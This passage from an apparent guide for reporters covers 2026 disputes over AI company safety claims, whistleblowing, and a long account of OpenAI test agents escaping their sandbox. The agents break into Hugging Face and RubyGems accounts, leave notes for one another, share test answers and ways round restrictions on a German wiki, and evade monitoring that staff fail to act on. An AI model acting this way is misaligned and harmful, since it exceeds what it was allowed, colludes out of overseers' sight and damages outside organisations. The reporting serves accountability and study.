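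Public documents support two of the organisers' specific charges. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's stock market filing described each version of Claude helping to build the next as a "virtuous cycle" and a potential advantage over competitors. In February, Anthropic also removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. The signatories wrote that Anthropic had weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair in this case, since the company published the new policy and critics responded to it openly. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a third charge, that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Whether that is true depends on what its lobbyists asked for.

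The signatories objected to Anthropic presenting itself as uniquely responsible while taking part in the same race as its rivals. They did not claim to have measured whether it is less safe than those rivals. None of the charges shows that it is, so someone could accept every factual charge and still prefer Anthropic to win.

In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) thought that the statement was vague enough for almost anyone to sign and that some signatories had interests of their own. Verdon, for example, fears that Anthropic will use safety rules to lock out competitors. However, Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly available AI models, found the statement too strong to sign, though he agreed that Anthropic was seeking power.

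Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that numerous AI safety groups agreed privately but feared losing relationships or future funding. He did not name the groups, so reporters can't treat them as unlisted signatories, but the conflict of interest he described is plausible. The Center says that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the share sale has given them much more to donate. That is awkward for anyone relying on safety nonprofits to check Anthropic's claims.

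Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei addressed the criticism in his essay of 30 November. He wrote that his strategy, a "race to the top", means adopting responsible practices that competitors then copy because job candidates, customers and journalists reward them. He said it does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. He admitted that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up, and that the company had made many mistakes. He added that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

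This is a coherent defence, and reporters can check some of it. If the theory is right, rivals should adopt Anthropic's practices after Anthropic does, as OpenAI promised to do with embedded evaluators. But the theory also predicts that rivals will follow if Anthropic weakens its practices, and outsiders can't tell from Amodei's account whether the improvements outweigh the acceleration.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

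Shoker's worry about distraction has a long history. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is partly about how readers respond to news, which researchers can test.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

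Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias, than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines directly distract readers from present problems.

It does not fully answer Shoker. People can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for debate. A few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage led by chief executives. Newspaper counts are somewhat reassuring about the period before the 2026 warnings, because societal risks appeared far more often than existential ones in the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for September 2026, which would be the strongest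 test of the distraction argument.

Warnings of catastrophe may not be an effective way to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. The study contains no evidence about what companies intend, though a cynic could conclude that they prefer to discuss the danger least likely to mobilise voters. For reporters, the practical lesson is that a story about loss of control will probably mean more to readers if it names the organisation whose servers an agent broke into and explains what the intrusion cost.

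## Investigations, leaks and staff who speak out

Executives at AI companies choose which warnings to publish. They usually don't release the contracts, staffing figures and lobbying drafts that would help a reporter check those warnings, so reporters have to get that material some other way.

### How reporters find what a company has not published

A document is usually the best evidence, because it shows the exact wording and the reporter can ask the company whether it is genuine. It can still mislead, because a draft may never have become policy, a contract may contain a threat that nobody carried out, and whoever leaked the document chose what to leave out.

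Reporters also look for several insiders who give the same account. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Politico had three sources for its October 2026 story that Anthropic was pitching a bill to Congress. Several sources can establish a fact that nobody wrote down, but their agreement means little if they all heard it from the same colleague. A careful reporter therefore asks each source what they saw firsthand. Readers can't repeat that check when the sources are anonymous.

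Companies also leave a public record in court papers, job advertisements, lobbying registers and archived web pages, like those that showed Forlini how Astra's hallucination rate had changed. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anyone can verify that figure, but it doesn't show whether the lobbyists wanted stricter or looser rules.

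When a company refuses to give a number, a reporter can sometimes estimate it from outside data. This can show roughly how large the number is and put pressure on the company to correct the estimate. But an exact-looking figure can hide how rough the counting was.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future superintelligent AI, left the company. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, saw the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign and found that it was one reason former employees rarely criticised the company in public.

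The programmer Willison reproduced the main passage of Piper's story on his blog. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

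Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could easily have taken former staff's silence as a sign that they had few complaints.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers should never have contained such a provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

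Piper then published documents that made this harder to believe. One termination letter, signed by senior executive Jason Kwon, told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Altman himself had signed company papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity.

The documents prove that OpenAI threatened in writing to take people's equity and that senior executives signed the documents. They don't prove that Altman read what he signed, and they don't contradict his statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

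Within days, OpenAI said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Outsiders still couldn't easily tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, pointed out that nobody could be confident a former employee had been released unless that person clearly said so, and invited those who were free to add their names to a public list. Leaked contracts are also easy to misread. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the post had read a separate clause too broadly, and that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The post's writers conceded that he might be right.

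In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had banned criticism. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

### Counting safety staff from outside

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. The companies declined to say, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number. The column, which Mint republished, put the total at 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

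Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

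This method misses employees who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety, and it can count a temporary fellow as a full-time employee. It also has no good way to count an engineer who spends half the week on safeguards.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but again declined to provide their own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the true number. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said its team was extensive. xAI did not respond.

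Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since people outside a company's safety department can also do safety work. But it makes the claim very hard to check, because a company that regards safety as part of everyone's job can defend almost any figure for its safety staff. The columnist's main point would hold even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, because they would still make up less than 7% of the workforce.

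The estimate can't show whether 373 people are enough. The column mentions that about a dozen people at DeepMind, out of roughly 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize. The columnist used this example to argue that companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian projects, but it also shows that headcount is a poor guide to results.

The columnist concluded that having to search LinkedIn for the answer suggests safety may not be the priority that companies claim. This isn't proof, but the suspicion is fair, because a company with an impressive number would have had an obvious reason to publish it once the low estimate came out.

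Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic is probably out of date. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's essay of 30 November, says that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. If Glass.ai's figure was roughly right, these transfers could double it.

### Anthropic's confidential bill

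Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, said Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, so readers could compare the draft with the company's public position.

Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after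 a safety backlash*, adds that the draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the draft made a dangerous model very hard to stop. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Hashim credited Anthropic with better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

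Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more sympathetic. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes him as seeing a respectable reason to limit the government's emergency powers, since a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that summer. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, attacked the draft because he said it would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

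Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied for the company on 18 October. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for outside evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look, and that Anthropic was considering how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

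Cimino replied that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had missed the main complaint. He accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but a draft sets the starting point for bargaining, and he took this one as evidence that Anthropic was content with a weak compromise.

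He also objected that the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far below the thresholds. That is true of the thresholds for blocking a model, but Cimino said the draft requires a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

The leak showed what Anthropic had asked for, which lobbying registers don't record. It can't show why Anthropic chose those terms, and the text is consistent with either commercial self-interest or fear of a hostile government.

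Anthropic's public position changed afterwards. In his November essay, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. Anthropic had said it was already working on new proposals, so the leak may not be the only reason for the change. But two days after Politico published the bill, Cimino responded directly to the criticism by promising to reword it.

### Employees who warn the public

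On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after Piper's first story, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* summarises their central argument that employees are often the only people who can see what happens inside these companies. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

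The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish employees who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed and may misjudge what is safe to reveal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

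On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Under the exit terms Piper uncovered, a former employee who criticised OpenAI like this would have risked losing their equity. Coxon has not said what he signed, but his case suggests that former staff now feel freer to speak.

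Coxon gave up the equity, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, but his warning contained little new evidence. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead to safety compromises later. He also said that models can detect when they are being tested, which developers had already acknowledged in their system cards. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had said much the same before.

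Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a more informative reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger still worked at the company and was in a position to know. A reporter could follow up by asking Anthropic what such a plan would contain and when it expected to have one.

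Public resignations are a poor guide to what most staff think, because alarmed employees have a reason to post and satisfied ones seldom announce that they are staying. A survey with guaranteed anonymity would measure opinion inside a company better, though it couldn't show who was right.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warning had jolted some members of Congress, though three senators were already working on the bill. Some coverage gave the researchers too much credit. Despite its headline, Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) is mostly about a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

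### What the law protects

A whistleblower's legal protection depends on what they report and whom they tell.

| Law | What a person can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A violation of any law or regulation | The government or their own company |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of the AI safety rules in SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people in the company |
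| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public |

California's rules matter most because several leading developers are headquartered there. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a serious danger to the public when no law has been broken. It also warns that companies can defeat whistleblower laws through the agreements they make employees sign.

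SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A developer can't punish them for reporting it or use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to senior management. Anthropic endorsed the bill, including its whistleblower rules, in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

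However, SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on making models faster and discovers a danger may have no protection. The law also uses the same high threshold for a catastrophic risk as Anthropic's draft bill, so it doesn't protect an employee who thinks a product could kill ten people if the product breaks no law. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists either, and Coxon's post on X would not have qualified even if he had revealed a specific danger.

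EU law gives more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It protects a person who tells the press after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But the person must be reporting a breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Someone whose complaint is that the rules are too weak has no protection, and it is doubtful how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco.

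The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect people who report dangers to public safety as well as violations of law. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House discussion draft from June 2026 includes whistleblower protections. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists such protections among the duties in Anthropic's leaked bill. Cimino said the bill would also let states keep their own whistleblower laws.

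Federal securities law also protects employees who report that a company has misled investors. It became more useful to Anthropic's staff when the company's shares began trading in November. An employee could use it to challenge a false safety claim in a stock market filing, but not to report a danger the company had described honestly.

### Confidentiality and pressure on critics

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. They have to protect their customers' conversations and keep useful details from rivals and criminals. Frequent leaks could make staff even more reluctant to put their doubts in writing. Negotiators also need to try out ideas privately, and Cimino said Anthropic had circulated its bill to get early feedback from policymakers.

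These reasons justify protecting particular facts but not banning criticism for life, and they do little to explain why a company would refuse to say how many people work on safety. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that companies needed to protect trade secrets, so the disagreement is over who decides what counts as a trade secret.

Companies can also use court subpoenas to demand information from their critics. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. During the case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News.

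That October, Calvin, who would later criticise Anthropic's draft bill, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena for him and Encode. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then trying to get passed. He accused the company of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics. Encode objected to the demand and did not hand over the messages.

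Tyler Johnston also received a subpoena. He runs the Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Johnston said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Kwon, whose signature Piper had found on the exit papers, said OpenAI had good reason to ask whether Musk was behind Encode, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode.

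OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask Encode about Musk's money, since Encode had involved itself in the case. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill, or the names of the reporters Johnston had talked to. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Demands like these can discourage criticism even if the company withdraws them or a court rejects them, because a small non-profit has to pay a lawyer to respond, and a former employee who hears about them may decide not to call a reporter.

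## How the facts about the 2026 containment failures came out

In July 2026, during internal tests, OpenAI's models left their sandbox and broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI worked out a week later that its own models were responsible, and the rest of the story came out gradually until late September. Much of it came from the news agency Reuters, an AI safety nonprofit called the Nightingale Collective, and Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany.

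| Date | Who made it public | What earlier accounts had lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agent ran on OpenAI's own models |
| 24 July | Reuters | The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week to notice |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline of what the agents did in its systems |
| 28 July | Reuters and OpenAI | The agents had also entered accounts at other services |
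| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The trouble had begun in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July |
| 4 September | Nightingale and Reuters | OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI knew |
| 11 September | Nightingale | OpenAI's agents had attacked the software site RubyGems in May |
| 16 September | Wiedermann-Moeller and Reuters | Agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as 13 May |
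| 25 September | OpenAI | Another model had escaped its sandbox less than a week earlier |

### The first two weeks

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the intrusion ended. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal data and credentials, that it had told law enforcement, and that it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It did not know which model the agent ran on, but considered either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It did not suggest that an AI company might have lost control of a test.

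In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving inside the company's network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had taken them, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

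OpenAI (2026) told the public about the break-in the next day. It called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", named one of the models involved and promised a technical report. The company described its findings as preliminary and could have spent weeks investigating before saying anything. It deserves credit for announcing the break-in that quickly, because no law required it to.

OpenAI was less open about timing in the announcement. It gave no dates for the attack and did not mention how long it had taken to notice. Straight after describing the attack on Hugging Face, it wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so many readers probably concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. But OpenAI explained in August that the alert concerned activity in its own network. The alert came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended,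 and at first nobody connected the two.

On 24 July, Reuters published the missing dates in a story that The Straits Times carried as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its notice. Three sources also described earlier signs of trouble, including notes an agent had left, apparently for future versions of itself.

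An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. Readers could not judge that complaint in July, but in August OpenAI published its own dates, which closely match Reuters'. The clearest difference is the date of the first contact between the two companies, which Reuters put at around 20 July and OpenAI at 17 July. That may be one of the errors the spokeswoman had in mind, but the earlier contact was only the customer enquiry, made before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Reuters was too generous to OpenAI on a more damaging point. It wrote that at least a week had passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation, but the first signs dated from May.

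Hugging Face published its technical account on 27 July, with 23 printed pages covering about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called it extremely detailed. The following day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own announcement. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, found that each account contained facts missing from the other. OpenAI named outside software in its network that had needed an urgent repair, which Hugging Face had not identified. Hugging Face revealed that Anthropic's models had refused much of the work when its staff tried to use them against the attack.

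Hugging Face also had to correct its account. Reuters reported on 28 July that the agents had reached the cloud company Modal Labs, and a day later Hugging Face updated its post to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The agents had used an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. By then Hugging Face was not entirely independent of OpenAI, which had contributed to its post and given it access to a programme for security teams. Hugging Face still published far more than OpenAI did that month.

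Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends the caution of the first notice, since Hugging Face had not finished its assessment. He also warns against reading too much into careful wording. Finding no large-scale copying in the logs that investigators reviewed, for example, does not mean that nothing left the company. The same warning applies to OpenAI's update of 28 July. OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, and mentioned in brackets that its models had entered "a few accounts" during other evaluations. This wording did not rule out the incidents that outsiders uncovered in September.

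### What OpenAI's staff had seen

OpenAI gave a last-minute talk at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and released the video the next day. Willison (2026) used the video to reconstruct the events by date in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to the talk, agents began leaving notes for one another in May and first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May. This supported what Reuters' sources had said about the notes. OpenAI also explained how the cancelled credentials had led it to realise that it was responsible.

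Willison's timeline shows what the agents did in May and June but not whether anyone at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI answered that question in the report of 26 August. Its staff had missed three opportunities to understand the problem:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and those on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
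- On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and repaired it, then restarted the evaluations two days later. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July alert did not know how the agents were communicating or what it meant. They evidently did not have the same information as the people who had seen the problem in May. The problem of many hands affected OpenAI's own staff as well as outsiders.

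OpenAI worded its admission differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". Only the summary's wording admits a failing. Bloomberg's Metz and Stone, Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, all quoted the "could have" wording. Their stories were still critical, but a reporter who compared the documents would have had a stronger quotation.

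OpenAI also admitted that it had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. When staff later tested the current version on records of the incident, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No outsider could have discovered this, and only OpenAI can repeat the test, but it had little reason to invent a result that makes the break-in look preventable.

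Forlini noticed that the technical report did not include the prompt (the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents), and OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. The omission matters because the wording might show how far the researchers had encouraged persistence or limited what the agents could do. She also missed the agents' messages to one another, which OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. Those were easier to find because OpenAI had printed several in the summary. METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day.

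### What outside researchers found

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd began searching the public web for other traces of agents acting without permission. They found about 18,000 posts by agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers. The agents had written them, mostly in May and June, to share answers to their test questions and ways around their restrictions. The two researchers and two colleagues published the findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* and released the data so that others could check their analysis.

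Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reported that about half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone can choose a username or rent a server, so this only suggested a link to OpenAI. The visitor records were stronger evidence. Internet addresses that the researchers linked to OpenAI first appeared on the site on 21 June, and the agents' activity almost stopped the next day. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found the messages and intervened, 75 days before they published their findings.

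Reuters reported on the wiki the same day. Two of its sources said OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks. Four others described resistance to a wider internal review, including from legal advisers, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Neither side published a document that would settle the matter.

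OpenAI also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication. OpenAI could fairly object to being asked about detailed findings it had not seen, but it did not need the report to say whether its agents had used the wiki, and it confirmed the next day that they had. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited for the Reuters story.

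In the statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not announced the incident when it happened because it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) as a research question to discuss in documents such as system cards. It said it had already described agents using the internet in unintended ways, and considered the wiki a similar case. OpenAI also said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents, and promised to share a framework within weeks.

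This explanation is plausible as an account of how researchers think, but it is a much weaker reason for not telling the people affected. The wiki's moderator was deleting the agents' pages in June, and a general passage in a system card would not have revealed whose agents were writing them. A company can tell a site's owner what happened without waiting for an industry standard, though OpenAI was right that no clear standard existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI had signed did not cover this kind of event.

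OpenAI had a better defence against the criticism that its August report left out the wiki. It said the two incidents were unrelated, and the researchers also thought a different group of agents was probably involved.

Nightingale published its second discovery a week later. RubyGems, a site where programmers share software, had come under attack on 11 May and stopped accepting new users for several days. A member of its security team announced the attack on 12 May, but the public didn't learn who was responsible for another four months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, Nightingale traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing the names the attackers used and the files they were looking for with those on the wiki.

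OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had done so to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The statement describes what the agents were trying to achieve but leaves out the hours that RubyGems staff spent dealing with the attack. Nightingale also reported that the agents had tried to steal users' credentials, though it is unclear whether they succeeded.

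Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery also concerned Hugging Face. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts on 13 May and sent the company's servers oddly formatted files. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, another Reuters story, reports that he and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in, though there was no sign they had found one. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne agreed that the activity matched the agents' known behaviour.

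An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had already disclosed the event of 13 May. That is partly true. Its August report described an agent using someone else's exposed credential to look for a file on Hugging Face, but the researchers said the probing went further than that.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in if it had noticed the probing. He may be right, but noticing was not enough in the other cases. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the evaluations continued.

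### How long the public waited

The delays look very different depending on when the count starts.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, 20 July | OpenAI's admission, 21 July | 1 day |
| The intrusion at Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI's admission, 21 July | 10 days |
| Agents first reach the internet in OpenAI's account, 26 May | OpenAI's admission, 21 July | 56 days |
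| OpenAI-linked visitors appear on the wiki, 21 June | Nightingale's report, 4 September | 75 days |
| Agents probe Hugging Face, 13 May | OpenAI's partial account, 26 August | 105 days |
| Agents attack RubyGems, 11 May | Nightingale's report, 11 September | 123 days |
| Agents probe Hugging Face, 13 May | Reuters' fuller account, 16 September | 126 days |

OpenAI measures its response to the Hugging Face break-in from 20 July, and said in September that it had disclosed the incident "the very next day". That is the right starting point for judging the company's candour, because it couldn't disclose what it didn't know. For an organisation whose systems an agent has entered, it is more useful to count from the intrusion, which includes both the time OpenAI took to notice it and the time it took to disclose it, since OpenAI is responsible for both.

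The 56 days are probably an underestimate. They start from the date in OpenAI's own account, but Nightingale's work on RubyGems shows that agents were already acting on outside systems on 11 May. Some facts also came out after 21 July. The public first heard about the 26 May internet access at Black Hat, and learned only on 26 August that an internal team had noticed it.

### What OpenAI withheld and what it did not know

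During the summer, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was hiding other incidents or had not found them, which is the ambiguity in Dye's model of disclosure. By mid-September there was an example of each.

OpenAI withheld the wiki incident. It must have known about the incident, because it said it had judged it similar to behaviour it had already described. Reuters' sources and the visitor records also suggest that the company knew, although the records can't show when senior managers found out.

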